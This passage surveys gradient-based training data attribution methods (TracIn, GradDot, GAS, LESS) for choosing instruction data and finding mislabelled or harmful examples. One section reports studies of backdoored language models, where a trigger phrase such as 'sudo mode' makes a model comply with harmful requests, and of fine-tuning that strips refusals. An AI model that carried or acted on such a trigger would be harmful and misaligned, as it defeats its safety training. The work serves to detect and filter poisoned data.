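Similar reversals happen in larger networks. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the features of animals and plants. It learned to separate animals from plants first and mammals from birds later. Training on "dog" lowered the loss on "sparrow" in the early stage, since both are animals, but raised it in the later stage, since only one is a bird. They used a different influence score from TracIn, but confirmed the pattern by retraining without "dog". When they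 left out an example for only a short period, the loss changed most if that period coincided with the peak in the example's influence.

Pruthi and colleagues found that the training examples with the highest self-influence differed between checkpoints of their CIFAR-10 classifier. They ranked the training images by self-influence at epochs 30, 150 and 270 and counted the mislabelled ones in the top tenth. The list from epoch 30 had more deer and frogs, while the one from epoch 150 had more trucks. They attribute this to the model learning different classes at different times. A single checkpoint would therefore favour whatever the model was learning at the time.

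*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) recommends sampling checkpoints where the loss is falling steadily, and more densely where it falls fastest. It advises against the very start of training, when the loss fluctuates, and the period after convergence, when the gradients are tiny. On the MNIST network, TracInCP matched TracIn computed at every step more closely when it used checkpoints with a large reduction in loss than when it used the same number of evenly spaced ones. A single checkpoint from the middle of the run also gave a closer match than the last one. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) follows a similar rule and uses three checkpoints, each after a substantial drop in the loss on held-out data.

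For language models there is an exact reason why late checkpoints carry less information. Yu and colleagues compare the usual loss on a token, $-\log p$, with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. Differentiating both with respect to $p$ gives $-\frac{1}{p}$ and $-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, so

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

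The two gradients have the same direction, but the usual one approaches zero as the model becomes confident. In the example about the three daughters, suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "Alice" from 0.1 to 0.99. The factor $1-p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.01, so, other things equal, the gradient from "Alice" becomes 90 times smaller. The example then looks irrelevant because the model has learned it.

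Researchers have not agreed on how many checkpoints to use. Pruthi and colleagues used nine for CIFAR-10, six for their classifier of Wikipedia abstracts and three for the much larger ImageNet, and Yu and colleagues used eight. On MNIST, more checkpoints brought TracInCP closer to TracIn, especially if the loss was falling fast at those points. But each checkpoint adds a full pass over the pool, and agreement with TracIn does not guarantee a better subset. Wang, Mittal and colleagues warn that TracInCP can deviate significantly from the idealised score and that its results depend heavily on the checkpoints.

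### GradDot

Many researchers use only the final checkpoint. The learning rate is then the same for every example and drops out, which leaves

$$\text{GradDot}(z,z')=\nabla\ell(w_T,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_T,z').$$

TracIn scores are often computed at a single checkpoint to save compute, as Isonuma and Titov (2024) explain in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*. Using one checkpoint takes only one pass over the pool, and often only one was saved. The software library *dattri* (2024) treats this single-checkpoint version, GradDot, as a special case of TracIn, and some papers call it TracIn. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) and *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) compute their TracIn scores at the final checkpoint alone. A poor result for "TracIn" may therefore be a result for GradDot.

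The last row of the checkpoint table shows that the shortcut can go badly wrong. At the weights $(1,1)$, GradDot ranks C first. If the developer could select only one example and trained a fresh model on C, the first weight would end at $-1$ and the loss on the target would be 2, four times the untrained model's 0.5. Training on A alone would bring the loss to zero, and the checkpoint after pass 1 ranks A and B at the top. GradDot is accurate about the finished model, since a small step on C would improve it on the target, but the developer needs to know what will help a model that has not yet been fine-tuned. The example is extreme because the run trained far past the best point for the target.

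Isonuma and Titov tested the scores on a language model with 125 million weights, pretrained on a mixture of eight datasets. To find the true influence of each dataset, they removed it, retrained the model for the same number of steps and measured the change in loss on toxic language (ToxiGen), biased sentences (WinoBias) and false answers (TruthfulQA). They computed the correlation between these true influences and each method's estimates. GradCos is GradDot with the dot product divided by the lengths of both gradients. TracInCP used checkpoints 10,000 steps apart in a run of 40,000 steps.

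| Test set | Sizes of the eight datasets | GradDot | GradCos | TracInCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Equal | −0.123 | −0.050 | 0.207 |
| WinoBias | Equal | 0.418 | 0.524 | 0.082 |
| TruthfulQA | Equal | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.591 |
| ToxiGen | Different | −0.250 | −0.337 | −0.187 |
| WinoBias | Different | 0.446 | 0.496 | 0.183 |
| TruthfulQA | Different | −0.524 | −0.401 | 0.081 |

TracInCP did better than GradDot in four of the six cases, with an average correlation of 0.16 compared with 0.02. GradDot did clearly better on WinoBias both times. None of the three methods was reliable, and a correlation over eight datasets is a rough measure. Isonuma and Titov tried to make it more stable by averaging over parts of each test set. *Traceprop* (2026) also found a small advantage for using the whole run. Dot products with gradients summed over training scored 0.087 on its measure of attribution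 quality, compared with 0.031 for the final checkpoint and 0.006 for random scores. That advantage is within about one standard deviation and comes from a single run.

Extra checkpoints do not always solve the problem. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with four billion weights on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each answer. In their test with made-up functions, both GradDot and TracInCP with eight checkpoints recovered less than 35% of those documents. They then computed the training documents' gradients from the negative log-odds instead of the usual loss and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one of the hardest settings, this raised GradDot's recovery rate from 1% to 100%. Much of the influence that the final checkpoint seems to have lost was still in its gradients, but the factor $1-p$ and averaging over irrelevant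 tokens had hidden it. Changing the loss only rescales each token's gradient, though, so it cannot recover influence that changed sign earlier in training.

### Very large gradients

TracInCP is a sum of dot products, so it is sensitive to gradient length, as TracIn is. Let D be the variant of A whose right answer is 5. At the checkpoint $(0.1,0.1)$ its gradient is $(-4.9,0)$ and its score is 0.392, more than five times A's. A higher score is right for a single step, because a step on D lowers the target's loss by 0.272, four times as much as a step on A. But a model trained on D alone would end with a first weight of 5 and a loss of 8 on the target, compared with zero after training on A.

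Pruthi and colleagues filtered out misclassified examples like D before inspecting the proponents and opponents for their text and ImageNet classifiers. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the reverse effect as a low-loss penalty. Examples that the model predicts confidently have small gradients, so they look uninfluential at every checkpoint, however relevant they are.

Their remedy is to scale every gradient to length 1 before taking the dot product:

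$$\text{GAS}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\frac{\nabla\ell(w_{t_i},z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_{t_i},z')}{\lVert\nabla\ell(w_{t_i},z)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla\ell(w_{t_i},z')\rVert}.$$

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) introduced gradient aggregated similarity (GAS) to trace malicious training data. With a single checkpoint, GAS ranks examples in the same order as GradCos. In the two-weight model, A, B and D all score 0.071 and C scores $-0.071$, so D no longer dominates.

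Normalising also discards information, because an example with a longer gradient moves the weights further. Hammoudeh and Lowd say that gradient length significantly affects training, but that existing scores overemphasise it. After 50 passes over A and B, the model has almost nothing left to learn from A, whose gradient is $(-0.005,0)$. D's gradient is still about $(-4,0)$, yet GAS gives A and D the same score.

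## Finding and removing bad training examples

Long gradients make useful examples harder to find, but bad examples often have them. A developer can therefore also use influence scores to clean a pool by removing a small part of it and training on the rest.

### Two ways to prune

An example's self-influence, its influence on its own loss, is a sum of squared gradient lengths:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\lVert g_{t_i}(z)\rVert^2.$$

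A developer can remove the examples with the highest self-influence, which is an example's TracIn score against itself. This score needs no target set and cannot be negative. Alternatively, the developer can score every example against a target set with trustworthy answers and remove those with the lowest scores, which are the strongest opponents.

The two methods can remove different examples. Suppose the two-weight model trains on nine copies of A (input $(1,0)$, answer 1), one B (input $(0,1)$, answer 1) and one C, whose input is the same as A's but whose answer, $-1$, is now a labelling mistake. The model makes three passes at a learning rate of 0.1, with C in fifth place, and ends at the weights $(0.784, 0.271)$. The target set has one example with A's input and one with B's, both with the answer 1. The scores at that checkpoint are:

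| Example | Self-influence | Average influence on the target set |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy of A | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| B (rare but correct) | 0.053 | 0.027 |
| C (wrong label) | 0.318 | −0.019 |

The nine copies of A keep pulling the first weight towards 1, so the model never learns C's wrong answer and C's gradient stays large. Pruthi and colleagues expect mislabeled examples to be strong proponents of themselves because they are outliers with large gradients, and a training step on one lowers the loss on its wrong label.

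B is correct, but its self-influence is eleven times that of A because the model sees only one example like B in each pass and has not yet learned it. Removing the two examples with the highest self-influence would delete both the incorrect example and the only one that trains the second weight.

Scoring against the target set puts B at the top and C at the bottom, but only because the target set contains an example like B. If the target set contained only A's input, B would score zero, below every copy of A, and removing the two lowest-scoring examples would again delete both B and C.

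In real text, a high self-influence score can come from either noise or an unfamiliar domain. Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training*, scored passages in English, Hindi and Bengali, then scored the same passages with their words in random order. The scrambled passages scored much higher on average, but so did ordinary English text from an unfamiliar domain. Filtering by self-influence still helped. A model pretrained on the lower-scoring part of a web corpus beat one pretrained on a random part on all five of their tasks. On multilingual question answering after fine-tuning only on English, it scored 51.6, compared with 49.1 for the random part and 47.9 when they removed the low scorers instead. They also tried giving high scorers more weight early in pretraining, when large gradients drive learning, and less weight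 later, when a large gradient is more likely to mean noise.

An example can have high self-influence without being unusual. In a model of California house prices, Pruthi and colleagues found the highest self-influence in densely populated areas. They interpreted high self-influence as a sign that the model is memorising an example, and thought memorisation was reasonable where many houses are close together.

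### The mislabelling test

The standard test of self-influence is to plant errors in a dataset and count how many the ranking recovers. Pruthi and colleagues used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which belong to ten classes. They trained a classifier on the correct labels, then changed the labels of 10% of the images to the wrong class that the classifier scored highest, so that the errors resembled human mistakes. A new classifier trained on the altered data had a test accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 93.4% for the original.

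TracInCP ranked the training images by self-influence, using gradients from the last layer only. The first 10,000 images, 20% of the ranking, contained over 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong labels, or more than 80%. A random order would have found about 1,000. Influence functions and representer point selection, a method that expresses a model's output as a weighted sum of contributions from training examples, each found less than 50%. Correcting the labels found by TracInCP also improved test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other methods.

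Almost 6,000 of the 10,000 images in the first 20% of the list could still have correct labels. Deleting all 10,000 would remove many good images, including the unusual ones that are most useful for training the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues assumed that a person would look through the list, and they measured the benefit of correcting labels.

The classifier trained on the altered labels ended with 99.6% training accuracy, so it had memorised nearly all of the errors. Its gradients on them must have been small by the end of training, and most of the signal for detecting them probably came from earlier checkpoints. A developer who kept only the final weights might find far fewer errors.

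TracIn also beat the other two methods on MNIST, where the network was small enough to use all the weights instead of just the last layer. Computing TracIn at every training step found the errors slightly faster than TracInCP did.

### Wrong labels in language models

In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) ran a similar test on four language models instead of an image classifier: RoBERTa-Large (355 million weights), Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B (about seven billion weights). They pruned training examples by influence on a target set instead of by self-influence.

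They used eight tasks from GLUE, a language understanding benchmark that includes judging the sentiment of a sentence and recognising paraphrases. For each task, they took up to 4,500 training examples and flipped 20% of the labels. They fine-tuned each model on these for ten epochs with LoRA and computed scores at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Because they used only one checkpoint, their version of TracIn is GradDot. The target set was 500 validation examples with unchanged labels. They then removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest influence, fine-tuned again from the start, and measured test accuracy. They repeated everything with ten random seeds.

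The experiment included two baselines. Removing a random 30% of the training examples leaves the proportion of wrong labels at about 20%. An oracle, which knows which labels are wrong, removes all of those examples and enough correct ones to make up the 30%. A useful score should beat random removal and come close to the oracle.

### Which layers to use

Calculating gradients for every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation, so developers often score examples using only some of its layers. A language model first looks up a vector for each token in a table called the word embeddings. A stack of attention layers then combines the vectors, and a final layer, here a classification head, turns the result into an answer. Pruthi and colleagues often used the last layer. In 2022, Yeh and colleagues argued that the embeddings were the best choice.

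Their argument depended on cancellation. If training examples push a weight hard in opposite directions, the weight barely moves, yet every one of those long gradients still counts towards an influence score. They measured this for a group of weights $W$ as

$$\kappa(W)=\frac{\sum_{z}\lVert\nabla_W\,\ell(w,z)\rVert}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert},$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change that training makes to $W$. A value of 1 means that all the gradients point the same way. They proposed ignoring weights with high values, and the embeddings had the lowest.

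Vitel and Chhabra confirmed that the embeddings have low cancellation on average. The average was 2.2 to 3.5 in the three models for which they report it, compared with 4.0 to 17.7 for groups of attention layers. For some individual embedding weights, however, the gradients cancel completely. Cancellation also did not predict which layers were useful for finding wrong labels. Its correlation with accuracy after pruning was weak or absent for every model and method, ranging from $-0.4$ to 0.3.

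The two-weight model shows why a weight with high cancellation can be useful. At the starting weights, the gradient on the first weight is $-1$ for A and 1 for C. If the training set has one of each, they cancel exactly and $\kappa$ is infinite, so the rule would discard the first weight, even though it is the only one that distinguishes A from C. For a target with A's input and the answer 1, this weight gives A a score of 0.1 and C a score of $-0.1$. Correct and incorrect labels for similar inputs naturally produce opposite gradients. Vitel and Chhabra prove that for a wrong example and a correct one, there is a target example for which adding a weight with high cancellation widens the gap between their scores, but they acknowledge that for other targets it narrows the gap.

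In their pruning tests, the best layers depended on the model. For RoBERTa-Large, the smallest model, TracIn worked best on the embeddings, as Yeh and colleagues had found. For Qwen it worked best on layers 7 to 13 of 28. For Mistral, which has 32 attention layers, the choice made a difference of several points. The table gives test accuracy after pruning with TracIn, averaged over the eight tasks, for three ways of combining the scores:

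| Layers used for scoring (Mistral 7B) | Average | Rank | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 74.2 | 74.1 | 77.6 |
| Attention layers 0–7 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 78.6 |
| Attention layers 8–15 | 73.3 | 74.4 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers 16–23 | 70.8 | 71.2 | 77.7 |
| Attention layers 24–31 | 70.2 | 70.6 | 77.7 |
| Classification head | 70.2 | 70.6 | 77.7 |
| All of them | 70.2 | 73.3 | 78.3 |

The usual procedure, which averages over all layers and all target examples, scored 70.2, 3.4 points below random removal (73.6). The oracle scored 81.9.

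Vitel and Chhabra conclude that the middle attention layers are usually more informative than the embeddings. With TracIn on Mistral, though, the earliest attention layers did best, and they beat the embeddings by only one point. The case for the middle layers is somewhat stronger for DataInf, a fast approximation to influence functions that they also tested, which did best on layers 8 to 15, with an average of 75.7. The evidence against the classification head is clearer, since the head did badly for every model and every score as long as they averaged the results.

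### Averaging, ranking and voting

Averaging scores across target examples fails when a few large scores outweigh many small ones. Suppose a mislabelled example scores $-1$ on three target examples and $+5$ on a fourth, whose gradient is very large. Its average is 0.5, so it looks like a proponent. A correct example that scores 0.2 on all four has a lower average, so a developer who removes the lowest-scoring examples would remove the correct one first.

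Vitel and Chhabra tried two replacements. One, ranking, orders the training examples by influence for each target example and layer, then adds up each training example's positions, counting from the lowest influence. In the case above, the mislabelled example has the lowest influence for three of the four target examples, so it has the lower total and is removed first.

In voting, each target example and layer casts votes only against the least influential training examples. The lowest gets $v$ votes, the next $v-1$, and so on down to zero. If $r_{m,l}(z)$ is the number of training examples with less influence than $z$ on target example $m$ at layer $l$, the votes against $z$ are

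$$V(z)=\sum_{m,\,l}\max\big(v-r_{m,l}(z),\,0\big),$$

and the examples with the most votes are removed. A very high score from one target example can no longer cancel several low ones, because it contributes no votes at all. Both methods also leave out target examples that the model gets wrong, whose gradients tend to be the longest. Vitel and Chhabra used 30 votes in their main experiments. On Qwen, TracIn found the most wrong labels with between 10 and 50.

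When TracIn used all layers of Mistral, voting raised accuracy from 70.2 to 78.3, more than halfway from random removal to the oracle. On SST-2, the sentiment task, accuracy was 73.9 with averaging, 80.8 with random removal, 90.7 with voting and 93.8 with the oracle. On CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, voting scored 76.4, below the 77.9 for random removal. Voting made results worse when the scores were cosine similarities, which ignore gradient length.

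Voting makes the choice of layer much less important. The classification head is one of the worst choices with averaging, but with voting it is within a point of the best. The last layers of Mistral evidently held useful information about the wrong labels, which averaging over the target examples had hidden.

None of this worked on Llama-3.2 1B, where random removal averaged 76.3, compared with 68.9 for TracIn averaged over all layers and 73.2 with voting. The oracle scored 82.2, so the wrong labels were hurting performance, but the influence scores did not identify them. Many mislabelled examples had high positive influence, so removing the lowest-scoring examples kept them. Vitel and Chhabra suggest the cause is that the model has too few layers, 16 compared with 24 to 32 in the others.

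They then tried using only one of the LoRA matrices in two of Llama's middle layers. Cosine similarity with voting beat random removal, while TracIn with voting was no better than random. They picked that matrix because using it had caught the largest share of the wrong labels. They could compute that share only because they had planted the errors themselves, so a developer cleaning real data would not have this figure.

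### Harmful examples

Instruction data can also contain responses that are accurate but harmful, such as instructions for committing a crime. To find them, a developer fills the target set with harmful responses instead of desirable ones, then removes the strongest proponents of those harmful responses from the training data.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, argue that influence methods are bad at this. They mixed 20 harmful examples with different numbers of harmless ones and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the mixtures, after the models' developers had trained both to refuse harmful requests. The share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer from Llama-2 rose from 0.24% to about 90%. They then took new harmful prompts and checked how often the training example with the highest influence was itself harmful. The table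 compares GradDot with RepSim, a method that uses no gradients and compares the model's internal activations on the two examples:

| Harmful and harmless examples | GradDot, Llama-2 | RepSim, Llama-2 | GradDot, Mistral | RepSim, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 95.0% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 100% |
| 20 and 60 | 29.2% | 97.5% | 35.0% | 98.3% |
| 20 and 230 | 0.1% | 97.7% | 21.2% | 96.0% |

A random pick from the last mixture would be right 8% of the time, so GradDot did far worse than chance on Llama-2. For a harmful answer about insider trading, GradDot ranked an explanation of linear regression highest among the training examples. A few harmless examples with very large gradients could be outranking everything else and causing this consistent failure, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

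RepSim's lead is smaller by a stricter measure, the share of all harmful examples that appear near the top of the ranking. In the last mixture, that share was 51.3% for RepSim and 13.4% for GradDot on Llama-2, but only 16.1% and 10.7% on Mistral.

Li and colleagues also tested backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger phrase, such as "sudo mode", appears in the instruction, and then it complies with harmful requests. The task was to trace a triggered response to training examples with the same trigger. GradDot's accuracy on Mistral was 82.0% with one trigger in the data, 39.0% with three and 20.0% with five. RepSim never fell below 95.7% on either model.

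One of the three proposed explanations is error in approximating the inverse Hessian, which GradDot does not use. Another is that gradients become unstable as training converges, which applies to a score computed at a single late checkpoint.

They consider the third explanation the most fundamental. Influence scores measure changes in the weights, which may not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmful data and on harmless data moved its weights by the same distance, 0.13, although only the harmful data made the model unsafe. But the equal distances don't show that the weights moved in the same direction. The two models were 0.18 apart, about what one would expect if they had moved at right angles to each other. The models trained on harmful and on mixed data were still 0.16 apart even though they behaved alike, so these distances are weak evidence either way.

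Vitel and Chhabra reply that Li and colleagues used the default implementations, which average over all layers. Their Mistral results support this, since averaging did worse than random removal and voting fixed the problem. However, they did not repeat the tests on harmful or backdoored data. They did test the scores on grammar exercises and arithmetic problems that Li and colleagues had also used, where a good score should match a test question to training examples of the same type. The best layers varied with the model, dataset and method but were mostly between 20 and 24, whereas TracIn had done best on the first eight layers with Mistral's mislabelled data. These findings explain why the defaults can fail but do not give developers a reliable way to choose layers in advance.

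Later work got better results from gradients by changing the target set. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* that long harmful responses consist mostly of harmless words, whose gradients outweigh those of the few harmful tokens. For long responses, they therefore use confirmed harmful training examples as the target set instead of the model's own output. A safety classifier first flags suspicious examples, fewer than 200 out of more than 40,000, and people check these by hand. The method then ranks the whole training set by gradient cosine similarity to the target set.

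They hid 97 unsafe examples among 41,573 harmless conversations in one test and 65 in another, so about 0.2% of the data was unsafe, compared with 8% in the hardest mixture of Li and colleagues. They also added more than 120 examples in which the request was unsafe but the response was safe, to see whether the method would mistake refusals for harmful data. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high only if a method finds most of the unsafe examples while flagging few safe ones. The method beat the best existing safety classifiers by up to 7.5% on this measure, and models retrained on the filtered data were safer. Because the method begins with a classifier and a manual check, this result shows that gradients can extend a search that has already found some of the harmful data, but not that they can replace the classifier.

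The advantage was much larger, 44.1%, in a test on gender bias. The model's responses there were short enough to use directly as the target, without a classifier. Existing safety classifiers detect fixed categories of harmful content, which may not include biased assumptions about who does which job.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) reported less favourable results in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that shares two authors with that work. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and compared several influence methods, including GradDot and LESS, with RepSim and safety classifiers. The influence methods did substantially worse once the harmless data included safe refusals of harmful requests, which developers often add on purpose. A refusal resembles the harmful example in everything except the response, and deleting it could make the model less safe. In some settings, classifiers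 matched or beat the influence methods, so the extra computation needed for gradients is hard to justify for kinds of harm that a classifier already covers.

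## Adapting the score to instruction tuning

LESS (Low-rank gradiEnt Similarity Search; Xia et al., 2024) is the main adaptation of TracInCP to choosing instruction data. TracInCP needs the checkpoints of a finished run, which a developer who is still choosing the data doesn't have. It assumes plain gradient descent, but language models usually train with Adam. It also compares gradients by their dot product, which favours short responses. Finally, the gradients are too large to store for a whole pool, at 135 million numbers each.

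### The warm-up run

Ideally, the scores would use checkpoints from the developer's upcoming fine-tuning run. But those checkpoints depend on the selected subset, which depends on the scores. The base model is the only checkpoint that is the same for every possible subset.

Xia and colleagues get around this by first fine-tuning the base model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs. They save a checkpoint after each epoch and score the whole pool at all four. This warm-up run needs no target set, so it can be reused for any number of target tasks.

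To test whether the warm-up run was necessary, they scored the pool with different weights, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the top 5% each time, and averaged the results on MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH:

| Weights used for scoring | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None (random baseline) | 46.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, not fine-tuned | 46.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's own chat version | 46.2 |
| Warm-up on 5% of the pool, one checkpoint | 47.8 |
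| Warm-up on 5% of the pool, four checkpoints (default) | 49.3 |
| Warm-up on 25% of the pool, four checkpoints | 49.9 |
| Warm-up on the full pool, four checkpoints | 50.5 |

Without a warm-up run, the selection was hardly better than random. The chat model's gradients were no more useful than the base model's, even though it had already been instruction-tuned on other data. Xia and colleagues conclude that the scoring model must first train on data from the pool. A warm-up on the full pool added another 1.2 points, but it takes 20 times as many steps and already produces a model fine-tuned on all the data.

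Unlike the default, the rows without a warm-up run use a single set of weights. They also use plain gradients, because the Adam averages from pretraining were not available. The row with one checkpoint helps separate these effects. About half of the improvement from 46.2 to 49.3 came with the first warm-up checkpoint, and the rest with the next three.

Xia and colleagues suspect that several checkpoints help because gradients change a lot at the start of instruction tuning and much less later. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, measured the later drift on pools of 10,000 examples. They scored each pool at step 120 of a warm-up run, then scored it again with the pool's gradients from step 80 and the target's gradients from step 120. The two rankings correlated at 0.952 to 0.991, but the ranking that used older gradients left out 10% to 22% of the examples in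 the top tenth at step 120. Selection uses only the top of the ranking, so small changes in the scores can still replace a fifth of the selected examples.

### Replacing the gradient with the Adam update

TracIn multiplies the gradients of two examples because a plain gradient step on $z$ moves the weights by $-\eta_t\,g_t(z)$. Adam moves them by $-\eta_t\,\Gamma(z,w_t)$ instead, where

$$\Gamma(z,w_t)=\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v+\epsilon}},\qquad \hat m=\frac{\beta_1 m_t+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t(z)}{1-\beta_1^{\,t+1}},\qquad \hat v=\frac{\beta_2 v_t+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t(z)^2}{1-\beta_2^{\,t+1}}.$$

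All the operations apply to each weight separately. $m_t$ is the running average of past gradients, and $v_t$ is the running average of their squares. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, commonly 0.9 and 0.999, control how slowly the averages change. The denominators correct for both averages starting at zero, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Nayak and colleagues use this version of the formula.

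The Taylor expansion behind TracIn holds for any small change in the weights, so the estimated drop in the target's loss becomes

$$\eta_t\;g_t(z')\cdot\Gamma(z,w_t).$$

The target example keeps its ordinary gradient because the model does not train on it. Its gradient only converts a change in the weights into a change in the loss.

Using the Adam update instead of the gradient can reverse the ranking of two examples. Suppose a model has two weights whose past gradients have typically been about 1 and 0.1, so $v_t=(1,\,0.01)$, and that $m_t$ is zero. The target's gradient is $(-1,-1)$, example E's is $(-1,0)$ and example F's is $(0,-0.2)$. The dot products with the target's gradient are 1 for E and 0.2 for F. Without bias correction, E's Adam update is $(-0.1,0)$ and F's is about $(0,-0.2)$, which changes the products to 0.1 and about 0.2. F now ranks higher because Adam takes larger steps,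 relative to the gradient, on weights whose gradients are usually small.

The circularity is worse here because $m_t$ and $v_t$ also depend on the earlier training data. LESS takes them from the warm-up run, along with the weights.

Using Adam updates instead of plain gradients had a modest effect. With a warm-up on the full pool, it raised the average score from 49.7 to 50.5, though plain gradients were slightly better on TyDiQA, at 58.1 compared with 57.9. Xia and colleagues also tried keeping only the sign of each gradient entry, which earlier theory had suggested as an approximation to Adam early in training, and this gave 47.8.

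The 0.8 advantage may be noise, since the same configuration, with Adam updates and a full warm-up, scored 50.5 in this experiment and 49.7 in a second one. Chen and colleagues ran the second experiment only once, with a single seed. They later left out the Adam averages and warmed up for only one epoch, mainly to save compute.

### Length bias

The loss on a response is the average of its token losses, so its gradient is the average of its token gradients. Token gradients that point in different directions partly cancel, and longer responses have more tokens whose gradients can cancel. Xia and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between the length of a response and the size of its gradient, and the Adam updates showed the same pattern.

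They offer a simple model of the effect. Let each token's gradient be a common part $\mu$ plus independent random noise of average squared length $\sigma^2$. The gradient on a response of $T$ tokens then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g\rVert^2=\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{T}.$$

If the common part has length 1 and each token's noise has length 10, the gradient has length about 10 for a one-token response and 1.4 for a 100-token response. Real tokens are not independent, so Xia and colleagues treat this only as a rough guide.

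A dot product can give a higher score to a larger gradient than to one better aligned with the target's. Suppose the target's gradient is $(1,0)$, a short response has the gradient $(3,4)$, and a long response has the gradient $(1.9,\,0.62)$. The dot products are 3.0 for the short response and 1.9 for the long one, so the short response ranks higher even though the larger component of its gradient is perpendicular to the target's. Dividing by the gradients' norms, 5 and about 2, gives cosine similarities of 0.6 and 0.95, so the long response ranks higher.

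LESS therefore uses cosine similarity. With $k$ warm-up epochs, and $w_{t_i}$ the checkpoint at the end of epoch $i$, the full score is

$$\text{LESS}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla\ell(w_{t_i},z'),\;\Gamma(z,w_{t_i})\big).$$

This is GAS with the Adam update in place of the pool example's gradient. The weight $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in epoch $i$. The learning rate falls during training, so using the exact rate at each step would favour examples that happened to come early.

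The table compares the two measures, with the average length of the selected examples in brackets:

| Benchmark and type of answer | Random 5% | Selected by dot product | Selected by cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (one letter) | 46.5 (105 tokens) | 47.3 (11 tokens) | 50.2 (15 tokens) |
| TyDiQA (a phrase from a passage) | 52.7 (105 tokens) | 52.3 (20 tokens) | 56.2 (44 tokens) |
| BBH (written-out reasoning) | 38.9 (105 tokens) | 37.4 (19 tokens) | 41.5 (101 tokens) |
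| Average score | 46.0 | 45.7 | 49.3 |

Selecting data by dot product produced a subset slightly worse than a random one. Switching to cosine similarity added 3.6 points, far more than the Adam update did. BBH answers spell out their reasoning, but the examples selected by dot product for that task averaged 19 tokens. Xia and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on short responses can't learn to write long ones.

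They think this happens because some tokens in a response help the target and others do not, rather than because of the first-order formula. In their view, the ideal method would select individual tokens, but the gradients for that would take too much computation. Yu and colleagues later did something similar by averaging the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document.

### What cosine similarity discards

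After normalisation, the score no longer estimates how far the loss will fall. In the example above, a single small step on the short response would lower the target's loss more than a step on the long one. As with GAS, a response the model has already learned can score as highly as one it has not.

Whether the lost information matters may depend on the stage of training. *CompassPlay* (2026) compares the dot product and cosine similarity as rewards for generating training problems whose gradients align with a reference gradient. On problems from outside the training domain, the dot product gave higher accuracy for most of the run, but cosine similarity overtook it at around step 160. Between steps 150 and 200, accuracy averaged 48.1% with cosine similarity and 45.2% with the dot product. The comparison used one run of each, with the same seed.

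LESS also doesn't fully remove the effect of gradient length, because it normalises the Adam update instead of the gradient. With $\beta_1=0.9$, the update combines a tenth of the example's own gradient with nine tenths of the running average $m_t$, which is the same for every example. Suppose Adam scales both weights by 1, the target's gradient is $(1,0)$ and the running average is $(0,1)$. An example with the gradient $(20,0)$ has the update $(2,\,0.9)$, whose cosine with the target's gradient is 0.91. An example with the gradient $(2,0)$ has the update $(0.2,\,0.9)$ and a cosine of only 0.22, although both gradients point in the same direction as the target's. Short responses tend to have larger gradients, so this would favour them. The size of the effect depends on how large an example's gradient is compared with the running average.

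The running average would be harmless in a dot product, where it adds the same amount to every pool example's score. Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, make the separation explicit. They hold both averages fixed after a warm-up, which turns the update into a rescaled gradient plus a term that all examples share. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) drops the shared term and keeps only the scale $s_j$ of each weight $j$ from the warm-up, which gives the score

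$$\eta\sum_{j}\frac{g_t(z')_j\;g_t(z)_j}{\sqrt{s_j}+\epsilon}.$$

This is simpler than the LESS update, and it leaves out the part that carries no information about the example.

### Length and format after normalising

The selected examples were still short for two of the three benchmarks. Their average lengths of 15, 44 and 101 tokens follow the kind of answer each benchmark requires, so much of the remaining preference for short responses may be appropriate. But Nayak and colleagues found that for all five of their target tasks, including mathematics and coding, subsets chosen with LESS scores contained shorter sequences than subsets chosen with two kinds of text embedding.

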